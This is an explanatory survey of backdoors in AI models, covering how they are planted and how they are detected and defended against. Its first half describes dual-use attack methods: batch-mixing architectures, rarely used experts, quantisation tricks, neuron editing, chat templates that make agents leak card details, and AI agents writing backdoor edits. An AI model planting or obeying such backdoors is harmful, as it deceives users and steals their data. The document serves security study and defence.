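### Reading other users' requests

A company that runs a model for many customers usually processes several requests at once, because this makes better use of its chips. It combines the requests into large tables of numbers, in which one customer's rows should never affect another's. This separation depends on the architecture, since every operation has to keep the rows apart.

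*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler and Petrov, 2025) describes altered architectures that mix data between different customers' requests in the same batch. The attacker becomes a customer and sends a request that activates the backdoor. The added operations can then copy another customer's data into the attacker's answer. They can also overwrite the other customer's answer. Childress and colleagues describe a version that can bias that answer slightly instead.

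The other customer doesn't have to type a trigger or do anything unusual, so this is a more serious threat than a misread photograph. But the attacker first has to get the altered architecture into the company's system, and can reach only requests that happen to share a batch with their own. Küchler and Petrov also present a check that analyses a model's operations and can prove that requests in a batch don't affect one another. Such a proof is feasible because the fault is in the design, whereas nobody has a comparable proof that billions of learned weights contain no backdoor.

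### Rarely used experts and compressed weights

In a mixture-of-experts language model, such as the largest K2-Horizon model, a component called the router picks a few specialised sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The published architecture gives the number of experts, but an attacker needs the weights to find out which ones the router seldom picks. With the weights, they can run ordinary text through the model and count how often the router picks each expert.

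An expert that the router seldom picks has little influence on ordinary answers, so it is a good place to hide a backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites BadMoE, a 2025 attack that plants a backdoor in rarely used experts and alters the router to send triggered inputs to them. Without the altered router, those inputs would seldom reach the experts containing the backdoor.

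Attackers can also use compression to hide a backdoor. Many models are too large for their users' computers, so people shrink them through quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. The rounding errors usually do little harm, but an attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose weights whose errors combine to cause harm.

Suppose a trigger activates ten weights of 0.6 and fifteen weights of −0.4. Their sum is $6 - 6 = 0$, so the trigger has no effect. If someone rounds the weights to whole numbers to compress the model, each 0.6 becomes 1 and each −0.4 becomes 0. The sum is then 10, and the backdoor works in the compressed copy. A tester would find nothing in the full-size model, even with the right trigger.

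Real compression rounds weights in much finer steps, so an attacker would have to coordinate many more of them. Langford and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Ma and colleagues that demonstrated backdoors planted through quantisation. The attacker needs the weights to prepare such a model, and the victim has to compress the attacker's version or download a copy someone else has compressed.

### Rewriting unused neurons

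An attacker with the weights can also plant a backdoor without training the model. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft did this by editing fewer than ten neurons in a language model, a method they call Lazarus. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the central idea by itself in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it.

Each block of a language model includes thousands of neurons that read the model's internal state and add something to it. In the last block, what they add directly changes the probabilities of the next token. In many current models, a neuron computes two scores from the internal state, $g$ and $u$, and combines them:

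$$a = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}} \times u$$

The larger $a$ is, the more the neuron pushes the model towards certain tokens. If both scores are 10, $a$ is almost 100, but if both are −10, it is less than 0.005. A neuron can therefore have a strong effect in one situation and almost none in others.

An attacker can learn the number and position of these neurons from the architecture, but needs the weights to find out which ones the model can do without. Zeng and colleagues found many neurons they could switch off with almost no effect on ordinary predictions. In two of the models, switching off 128 of them together made very little difference.

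The researchers then rewrote a handful of these neurons to react to the trigger. Each neuron produces one token of the payload, and each token the model writes helps activate the neuron for the next, until the payload is complete. The payload was a computer command. A short command needs only a few neurons, but its length doesn't limit the damage, because it can fetch and run a much larger program, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

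| Model | Edited neurons | Example sessions used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared in test sessions without the trigger, and the edited Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics test and a command-line benchmark. The attack also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT. The attack's results on Qwen are clearly weaker, especially with few examples, although Zeng and colleagues describe the larger models as equally vulnerable.

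These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model's predictions contained the whole payload. A live agent also has to write the command in the exact format its software accepts, and formats differ between products. An edited model produced the exact action 40% of the time in a format the researchers had not used to prepare the edit.

Even so, attackers gain far more from access to the weights than from access to web text. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents, and their rare-string backdoor worked on 1.8% of single attempts. The two experiments used different models and tests, but those differences can't explain most of the gap.

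It is less clear how long such an edit would last if the victim trained the model further. In the test by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, the hand-edited image networks lost their backdoor after one pass of training on new data. The Lazarus neurons hardly react to ordinary text, so training on clean data may give them little gradient and leave them largely unchanged. But that training could also change the internal state they take as input, and they might then stop responding to the trigger.

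Keeping a model's weights secret protects it from outsiders who would use this method, but not from an employee with permission to change the weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend that developers of closed models audit their weights too. Edited neurons look unusual enough for a scanner to search for them.

Attackers may not need to understand any of this themselves. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents planned and wrote the weight edits for backdoors in models that take both images and text. The agents ran the model on a few inputs, planned with almost no further testing, and made most of their changes in the first edit. Their circuits used four or five stages to condense evidence of the trigger into a single number and then amplify the attacker's chosen token.

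### Instructions hidden in a chat template

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so a small program called a chat template converts each conversation into that form. The template adds markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, and puts the operator's instructions into a system message, which models learn to treat as authoritative. It runs every time someone uses the model, and many downloads include it in the same file as the weights.

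In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by changing only the chat template. They added fewer than ten lines of code, which check whether the user's latest message contains a certain phrase. If it does, the template inserts an attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's own. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. The phrase can be an ordinary request that users are likely to make, so the attacker never has to contact them.

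The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. When the trigger phrase was present, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%, and the answers remained fluent. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered doctor instead of priest. Neither the trigger phrase nor the altered template had much effect without the other.

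Another instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. On average, the models did so in 90% of answers when the link was visible, 81% when it had to go in a part of the answer readers don't normally see, and 67% when they had to encode it. They never included it unless both the backdoor and the trigger were present.

A later version of the paper, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), added tests with agents. In all four triggered trials with a shopping agent, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server when the checkout form appeared, then completed the purchase as normal. In a larger benchmark of agent tasks, the attack success rate was 60.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 68.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8%.

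Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it acts, and in most failed attacks it either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space to reason. In every successful attack, its reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction, so an operator reading it could have noticed something wrong. Fogel and colleagues don't regard the lower rate as a sign of safety. They found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tend to be easier to exploit this way, but haven't shown that one causes the other.

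Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack because they examine what users type and what agents read, while the template adds its instruction separately. One defence lowered the attack's success rate against the Mistral model on a second benchmark from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it left the agent unable to complete any of its normal tasks.

Developers usually release full-size weights, so people who want compressed files mostly use ones made by volunteers. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for these copies. The site's automated scans raised no warning about several backdoored files that the researchers uploaded and later removed. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers published the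 later version of their paper.

The backdoor is easy to remove once someone suspects it. A template is readable text, so a user can compare it with the developer's original or replace it. Retraining the model would not remove the backdoor if the user kept the altered template. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate paper, uses the same kind of hidden instruction to interfere with models that classify text.

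GGUF files also contain the tokenizer's settings, including a table that gives every token a number. The model works only with these numbers, so if an attacker swapped two entries, it would receive one word when the user had typed another, even though its weights were unchanged. Fogel and colleagues warn that every component in such a file could be used for an attack, but they tested only the template. The original table also helps someone editing neurons, because it shows how many tokens, and so how many neurons, a command requires.

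### Altered copies of coding models

Ordinary fine-tuning is enough to turn a downloaded model into a backdoored one. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a test by AISLE, which sells AI security software. Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models, with 8 to 117 billion parameters, to repair security flaws and, when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to also insert a line that prints a harmless message.

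Most runs used 2,500 training examples. About a third showed Linux kernel repairs with the extra line. Another third showed the same kinds of repair, without the line, in similar code from other projects, including other operating systems. These clean examples taught the models to react to the Linux kernel rather than to all code in the same programming language. Clean examples also made the trigger more precise in experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

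In the tests, every model inserted the line in all 613 kernel repairs and in none of the 328 others. The result was the same for the three models that used mixtures of experts and the two that did not. All five still repaired the original flaw. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

Mada's test shows that one person can plant a reliable backdoor with few resources, but a real attack on the kernel would be harder. Anyone who read the proposed change would see a pointless extra line, whereas an attacker would need the model to write a flaw that experienced reviewers miss. Also, 463 of the test prompts came from only four kernel files, which Mada had kept out of training. The other 328 prompts came from elsewhere, too few to rule out that the models insert the line in up to about 1% of other repairs.

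*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues), which Microsoft published in November 2026, covers attacks on the post-training stage. It reports that poisoned datasets and altered checkpoints can each make a coding agent run an attacker's code on the victim's computer. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a public dataset is exposed to both attacks.

### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

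Researchers staged all of these attacks themselves. PoisonGPT, an altered language model on a public site, was also a demonstration, although Mada cites it to support the claim that the threat "has already happened in the wild." Zeng and colleagues explain that the company Mithril Security edited the model GPT-J in 2023 to repeat one falsehood, then uploaded it to prove that the altered copy would still do well on standard benchmarks.

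The best-known evidence of backdoored architectures in circulation comes from Guardian, a scanner made by Protect AI. According to Childress and colleagues, it examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures cover every kind of problem the scanner looks for, not only architectural backdoors.

Guardian labeled some models as containing architectural backdoors, including a file for a simulated football game, but no public analysis has shown that a trigger can activate any of the suspicious branches. Some may be harmless, since legitimate networks can also contain unusual branches. The survey classifies them as suspicious but unconfirmed.

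Confirmed attacks have used ordinary malicious software. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents contained code that stole passwords and access tokens. The code ran as soon as Python started, whatever model the agent used. Childress and colleagues also list malware found in models on Hugging Face in February 2024. An attacker who can get a victim to run a malicious program has little need for a backdoor in a neural network, which may be one reason nobody has confirmed such a backdoor in a real attack.

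### What the attacker needs

The attacks differ in how much of a model its developer has to publish before an attacker can prepare them.

| Weak point | What the attacker needs | What the victim must do |
|---|---|---|
| Added branch | The architecture | Use the attacker's version of the code, even with new weights |
| Requests mixed within a batch | The architecture | Run the attacker's version on a shared service |
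| Rarely used experts | The weights | Install the attacker's copy |
| Compression | The weights and the rounding rule | Compress the attacker's model, or install a compressed copy of it |
| Edited neurons | The weights | Install the attacker's copy |
| Fine-tuned backdoor | The weights | Install the attacker's copy |
| Chat template | The template and a model file to put it in | Install the attacker's copy and use its template |

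Secrecy would give very little protection against attacks that need only the architecture. A trigger detector made of logic gates doesn't depend on any particular design, and Langford and colleagues built backdoors into six other image networks for their study of reviewers. An attacker can add the same kind of branch to any popular public architecture and wait for someone to copy the altered version.

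Published weights help an attacker much more than published designs do. An attacker who has the weights can plant a backdoor, test it in private and release a copy that performs like the original. If the weights are secret, the attacker needs an insider or has to break into the developer's systems.

In every attack in the table, the victim runs something the attacker has altered. People who use the developer's original files are safe from these attacks unless someone has tampered with the files before release or with the software that runs them. Poisoned training data is a different risk because it can put a backdoor into the original model.

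## Detecting backdoors, and what open models give defenders

Someone checking a model for a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, the payload or whether a backdoor exists. The methods they can use depend on what they have access to. A developer has the training data, the weights and the running model. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights without the data, and a customer of a closed service can only send requests and read the answers.

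### Filtering the training data

A developer can start by checking where the data came from. Carlini and colleagues recommended including cryptographic hashes in image lists. Developers can use these hashes to detect files that have changed since the list was compiled, but not poison that was already in the original files.

Other methods examine the training examples themselves. In 2018, Tran and colleagues proposed a filter called spectral signatures, which assumes that the poisoned examples with a given label share something the clean ones lack. This is true if the poisoned examples all contain the same trigger.

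1. The developer trains a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For each label, they run all the examples through this network and record their features from a late layer.
3. They subtract the label's average features from those of each example.
4. They find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. They score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
6. They discard the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

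The method works because a trigger shifts the features of every poisoned example in roughly the same direction. If a share $q$ of a label's examples are poisoned and the trigger shifts their features by a vector $\delta$, the variance along that direction rises by

$$q(1-q)\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Suppose 5,000 images are labeled "speed limit", clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts features by 6 in one direction. If 500 of the images are stop signs stamped with the trigger, the variance in that direction rises by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 36 = 3.24$, which stands out clearly. The stamped images get an average score of about 30, compared with 1.4 for the clean ones. With only five stamped images, the variance rises by 0.036, and chance differences between the network's hundreds of feature directions would hide so small an increase.

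The filter therefore works best against large amounts of poison, and only when the poisoned examples share a trace it can detect. Poison made by gradient matching has no trigger, and the outlier filter that Geiping and colleagues tested caught little more of it than random deletion would have.

Pretraining text is harder to filter because a few hundred documents may be enough for a backdoor. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the poison, an attacker who needs $k$ documents to get through has to submit $k/(1-r)$. To get 250 through, the attacker has to submit 2,500 if the filter catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Graf and colleagues' figures imply that an attacker would need about 190,000 random comments to get 250 past existing filters. An extra filter that catches 99% of what remains would be a substantial obstacle, since it would raise this to 19 million.

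But this calculation assumes that the filter misses documents at random. If it consistently misses a certain kind, an attacker who finds that kind, for instance by testing texts on a published filter, needs hardly any extra documents.

False alarms are also a problem at this scale. The part of FineWeb that Zhang and colleagues searched has about 443 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 443,000 harmless ones. If the set also contained 2,500 poisoned documents and the filter caught 90% of them, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be harmless. A developer could delete them all without losing much data, but couldn't easily find out whether anyone had planted poison, or who.

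### Rewriting the data

A developer can have a language model rewrite all the training examples instead of deciding which ones to delete. Halloran and Bhatt (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data in *Be Kind, Rewrite*. For each training example, their software finds similar examples in a trusted collection and gives them to the rewriting model with instructions to produce a safe version. The developer then trains only on the rewritten text.

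The researchers took their poisoned data and most of the competing defences from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark for backdoors in language models. The backdoors were meant to make the models comply with harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate across five attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the total time for one of the tests on the largest model.

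| Defence | Attack success rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% | 6.5 |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 |
| Adjusting how randomly the model picks tokens | 67.1% | 6.1 |
| CROW, which changes the fine-tuning method | 68.6% | 9.2 |
| Rounding the weights | 71.5% | 4.7 |

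Most of the older defences barely worked. CleanGen did better and was the best defence for one of the four models, but it made the model take almost a hundred times as long to answer. Rewriting adds work only once, before training.

Even with the best method, nearly a third of the triggered prompts still produced harmful answers. Halloran and Bhatt prove that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but not by how much. The test also suited the defence, because a rewriting model can recognise instructions for a crime and tone them down. A false claim in ordinary prose is much harder for it to recognise, and most such claims survived when Graf and colleagues rewrote web text. Nobody has reported testing this kind of rewriting on the technical notes that Hu and colleagues used to plant their agent backdoor.

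### Limiting the effect of each example

Differentially private training takes another approach, which is to limit how much any single example can change the model. At each step, the software shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the total. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one example, and any set $S$ of possible models,

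$$\Pr[\text{model from } D' \in S] \;\leq\; e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[\text{model from } D \in S]$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. If the datasets differ by $k$ examples, the factor becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$.

Suppose clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with a certain harmful behaviour, and $\epsilon$ is 1. With one poisoned example, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million. With ten, it is at most about 2.2%. With 14, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. To keep the 2.2% limit against 250 poisoned examples, the developer would have to lower $\epsilon$ to 0.04.

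This is a worst-case limit, so the noise may protect a model better than the formula implies. But the noise obscures what the model should learn from clean examples, especially rare ones. In Geiping and colleagues' tests, using noise to stop most attacks made the networks much less accurate. Developers would rarely accept that loss to prevent an attack that may never happen.

### Reconstructing a trigger in an image classifier

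A defender with the weights can search for the trigger directly. Neural Cleanse, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. It relies on how little of an image a trigger needs to change. Getting a classifier to label any photograph as a speed-limit sign normally requires changing many pixels, but in a backdoored model, a small sticker is enough.

1. The defender picks a label $y$ and collects some clean images $x$.
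2. They search for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, such that the model gives every image the label $y$. A penalty keeps the mask small:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \ell\big(y,\; (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,\; w\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

3. They repeat the search for every label.
4. They compare the sizes of the masks. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, it is probably the attacker's label, and the pattern found for it approximates the trigger.

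Suppose a classifier's ten labels need masks of size 82, 88, 92, 96, 100, 104, 108, 112, 118 and 12. The median size is 98, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse divides each mask's distance from 98 by 14.8 (1.48 times the median distance) and treats a result above 2 as suspicious. The mask of size 12 gets $86/14.8 \approx 5.8$, and none of the others exceeds 1.4.

The search needs gradients, so the defender must have the weights. It also assumes a small, fixed trigger that works on almost any image. A faint pattern across the whole picture, like the one Chen and colleagues used, needs a large mask, so the search may miss it.

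### The TrojAI programme

From 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, paid several teams to build backdoor detectors and tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The results appear in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026).

The teams mainly used two types of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked well on small models when the teams had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but it became less reliable as models grew. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, took much more computing time but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially on the larger models in later rounds.

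Many false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A clean model can learn its own shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may then find a small pattern that changes the model's answer even though nobody planted it. The weakness is real, since an attacker could exploit the shortcut too, but finding it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the model.

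The detectors' accuracy also depended on how the test models had been trained. They still worked well when the architecture or source data changed, but a different learning rate or type of trigger could make them less accurate. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

A further experiment tested detectors on backdoors that didn't always work. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a 2024 round with language models, every backdoor had an attack success rate above 95%, and the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, AUC varied widely and fell to about 0.5 in the worst case. Weaker backdoors had made little difference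 in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

An attacker may accept an unreliable backdoor if many people use the model. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor was far less reliable than those the best detectors had been developed to find. The programme also left out agents and language models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

### Scanners for language models

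Neural Cleanse is difficult to apply to language models because they have no short list of labels to try and their triggers consist of whole tokens. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner, released that February, that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal the trigger.

1. The scanner gives the model only the special tokens that normally open a conversation, and lets it continue. Backdoored models tend to write out pieces of the examples used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger.
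2. It collects phrases that stand out in this text.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the phrases by how much they behave like a trigger.

Two of the signs it looks for are internal. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next token, concentrates on a trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The entropy, or randomness, of the output also drops sharply. A model choosing among 100 equally likely ways to start a poem has an entropy of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, which falls to nearly zero if the trigger makes it write one fixed sentence.

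The scanner also relies on backdoors responding to inexact triggers. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, in some models a single token, was often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers.

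Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

When the payload was insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. Insecure code varies from one answer to the next, so the output doesn't collapse to one sentence. This is a serious limitation because an attacker may well prefer such a payload.

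The scanner may also miss triggers that are situations or topics instead of phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment didn't run the whole scanner, but the scanner can't rank a trigger that never appears in the text it collects.

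Partial matches would also help the scanner less if the attacker had used clean examples to make the trigger more exact, as Mada did.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. If $h$ is the list of numbers at a certain layer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum

$$s = u \cdot h$$

and raises an alarm when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Training a probe means finding weights $u$ that separate two kinds of example, such as prompts with and without a trigger.

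The TrojAI researchers trained probes on language models whose triggers they knew. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 when the payload came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The signal usually appeared within the first few layers. The model's activity therefore reveals the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train a probe this way.

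Researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem with their sleeper-agent models by training probes on generic pairs of statements, such as a model answering yes or no when asked if it was doing something dangerous. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports AUC scores above 0.99 with such probes. However, Halloran and Bhatt cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues that found this kind of detection brittle and heavily dependent on the poisoning rate.

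A probe can also miss a backdoor if it looks for the wrong signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless Latin trigger in its pretraining data. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French. Through most of the later layers, language probes still classified the triggered model's activity as English, because the trigger's signal travelled in a separate direction.

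Even a probe with a very low error rate can raise many more false alarms than real ones if triggers are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains a trigger, and the probe catches every one but also flags 1% of ordinary requests. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the request to another model, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

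### Removing a backdoor

A defender who suspects a backdoor may try to remove it without finding the trigger. In fine-pruning, an early approach, the defender runs clean examples through the model, switches off the neurons that hardly respond, and fine-tunes the rest to repair any damage. This assumes that the backdoor uses separate neurons that respond to the trigger but hardly at all to clean inputs. If the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary tasks, pruning them also damages the model.

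Detecting a backdoor's trigger and stopping the behavior it causes may also involve different parts of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Intervening on other features, in the stream of information that passes from layer to layer, could stop it.

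Several methods retrain the model in a way that targets backdoors more directly than ordinary fine-tuning:

- Selective Amnesia, which Reese and colleagues call promising, first trains the model on wrong labels until it forgets its task, then reteaches the task with clean data. Since the clean data don't contain the trigger, the model has no reason to relearn the backdoor.
- Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The defender doesn't need to find an input that has the same effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved removal in the models tested.
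- *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and using it to remove the unknown one, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms.

None of these methods can prove that a backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether it still works, and some backdoors in the sleeper-agent replication came back after apparently disappearing. Removal methods that change only the weights also leave architectural backdoors in place.

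### Comparing a model's answers with its base model's

Some checks need only the model's outputs. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) addresses attacks like the one in PoisonForge, where an entire task, such as writing a poem, activates the behaviour. The defender compares the fine-tuned model with its base model, because scanning for a trigger phrase doesn't work against these attacks.

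The method, published in October 2026, first looks for the tasks that fine-tuning changed most. It gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to each next token. If these are $p$ for the fine-tuned model and $b$ for the base model, and $a = (p+b)/2$ is their average, the difference is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{a_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t b_t \ln\frac{b_t}{a_t}$$

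where the sums run over all possible tokens $t$. The result is 0 if the models agree and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they have no likely token in common. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the fine-tuned model gives them 50% each, $D$ is about 0.10.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the method then examines the three tasks with the highest average difference. It collects 90 answers from each model and reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's. For example, "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of one poisoned model's poems.

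The researchers tested 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the method identified the right task in 56 of them. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. Among the 53 models with an attack success rate of at least 60%, it identified the right task in 45. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of another 48, depending on the random seed.

The method depends on having the poisoned task on its list. When the researchers removed that task, 100 of the 108 poisoned models passed as clean. A longer list creates more chances for a false alarm. When the researchers examined the answers for all 141 tasks instead of the top three, the method flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

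It also looks for repeated wording. In one of the attacks it missed, the model had learned to mention birds, but the base model also often mentioned them in poems. A backdoor that inserted a different flaw into every program would produce no common phrase for it to find.

Access to the weights didn't help the researchers locate the poisoned task. Defenders don't need the complete list of probabilities either, since those of the five most likely tokens worked about as well. A company could therefore audit a fine-tuned copy of a closed model if the service gave access to the base model and returned these probabilities.

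### Limiting what an agent can do

A defender can also assume that a backdoor may exist and limit the harm it could cause. A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of a computer or network. The agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned had to download a program from the attacker's server. A sandbox that allowed connections only to approved addresses would block the download, whatever the trigger was. The agent that Zhan and colleagues tested couldn't have sent a file of credentials to an attacker if its operator had kept the file out of reach.

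These limits work equally well for open and closed models, and for backdoors that no scanner can find. They also protect against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and a backdoor can misuse any of them. A shopping agent has to handle card details, for example. An operator could require a person to approve each payment, though people may stop reading the requests carefully if they get too many.

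Sandboxes offer little protection when the harm is in the answer itself. A coding agent can write a subtle flaw without breaking any rule about files or network connections, so someone has to review the code or another program has to test it. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks on data and models with filters and monitoring during use.

### Backdoors that no one can detect

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker in their proof is a company that trains a model for a customer, so it has far more control over the model than someone who posts poisoned text on the web.

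One of their constructions works for any classifier. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker chose. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. If secure digital signatures exist, no one can do this in a realistic amount of time. Someone who can read the model's code might still notice the added check.

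Another construction keeps the backdoor hidden even from someone who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to simple networks in which the first layer has random weights and only the last layer is trained. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but picks the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient method can solve.

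Childress and colleagues conclude from this work that even full access to a model may not allow reliable detection. That is correct as a general warning, but the proof doesn't cover modern language models or deep networks in which training changes all the layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, assuming the attacker can hide signals in text without changing its apparent meaning.

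These results rule out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor. The backdoors people can plant with a few hundred documents may still be detectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the simple ones it was tested on.

### The dispute over publishing models

People who want to restrict open models can argue that attackers can use them as surrogates or distribute tampered copies, and that a developer can't recall a model after publishing it. An article in War on the Rocks adds that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks. The article calls backdoors an established feature of today's open models, but its evidence includes the unconfirmed warnings from Protect AI's Guardian scanner.

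Supporters of open models reply that defenders need the weights too. Microsoft's scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API. TrojAI could begin work on large language models partly because Meta released the weights of LLaMA in 2023. Independent researchers can also check each other's results on an open model without its developer's permission.

| Defence | Customer of a closed service | Someone with open weights | Someone with the weights and training data |
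|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or rewrite training data | Only data they supply for fine-tuning | Only data they add | Yes, if they can afford to retrain |
| Scan for triggers, use probes, prune | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compare answers with the base model's | If the service provides both | If the base model is available | If the base model is available |
| Limit an agent's actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Supporters also cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is a good argument against relying on a secret architecture, which attackers can often guess, but it applies less well to weights. Someone whose key leaks can replace it and keep the same system, whereas a model has no small secret part that its developer can change after publication.

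In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. Backdoors were a small part of the report, which covered open weights in general, including misuse by people who remove a model's safeguards.

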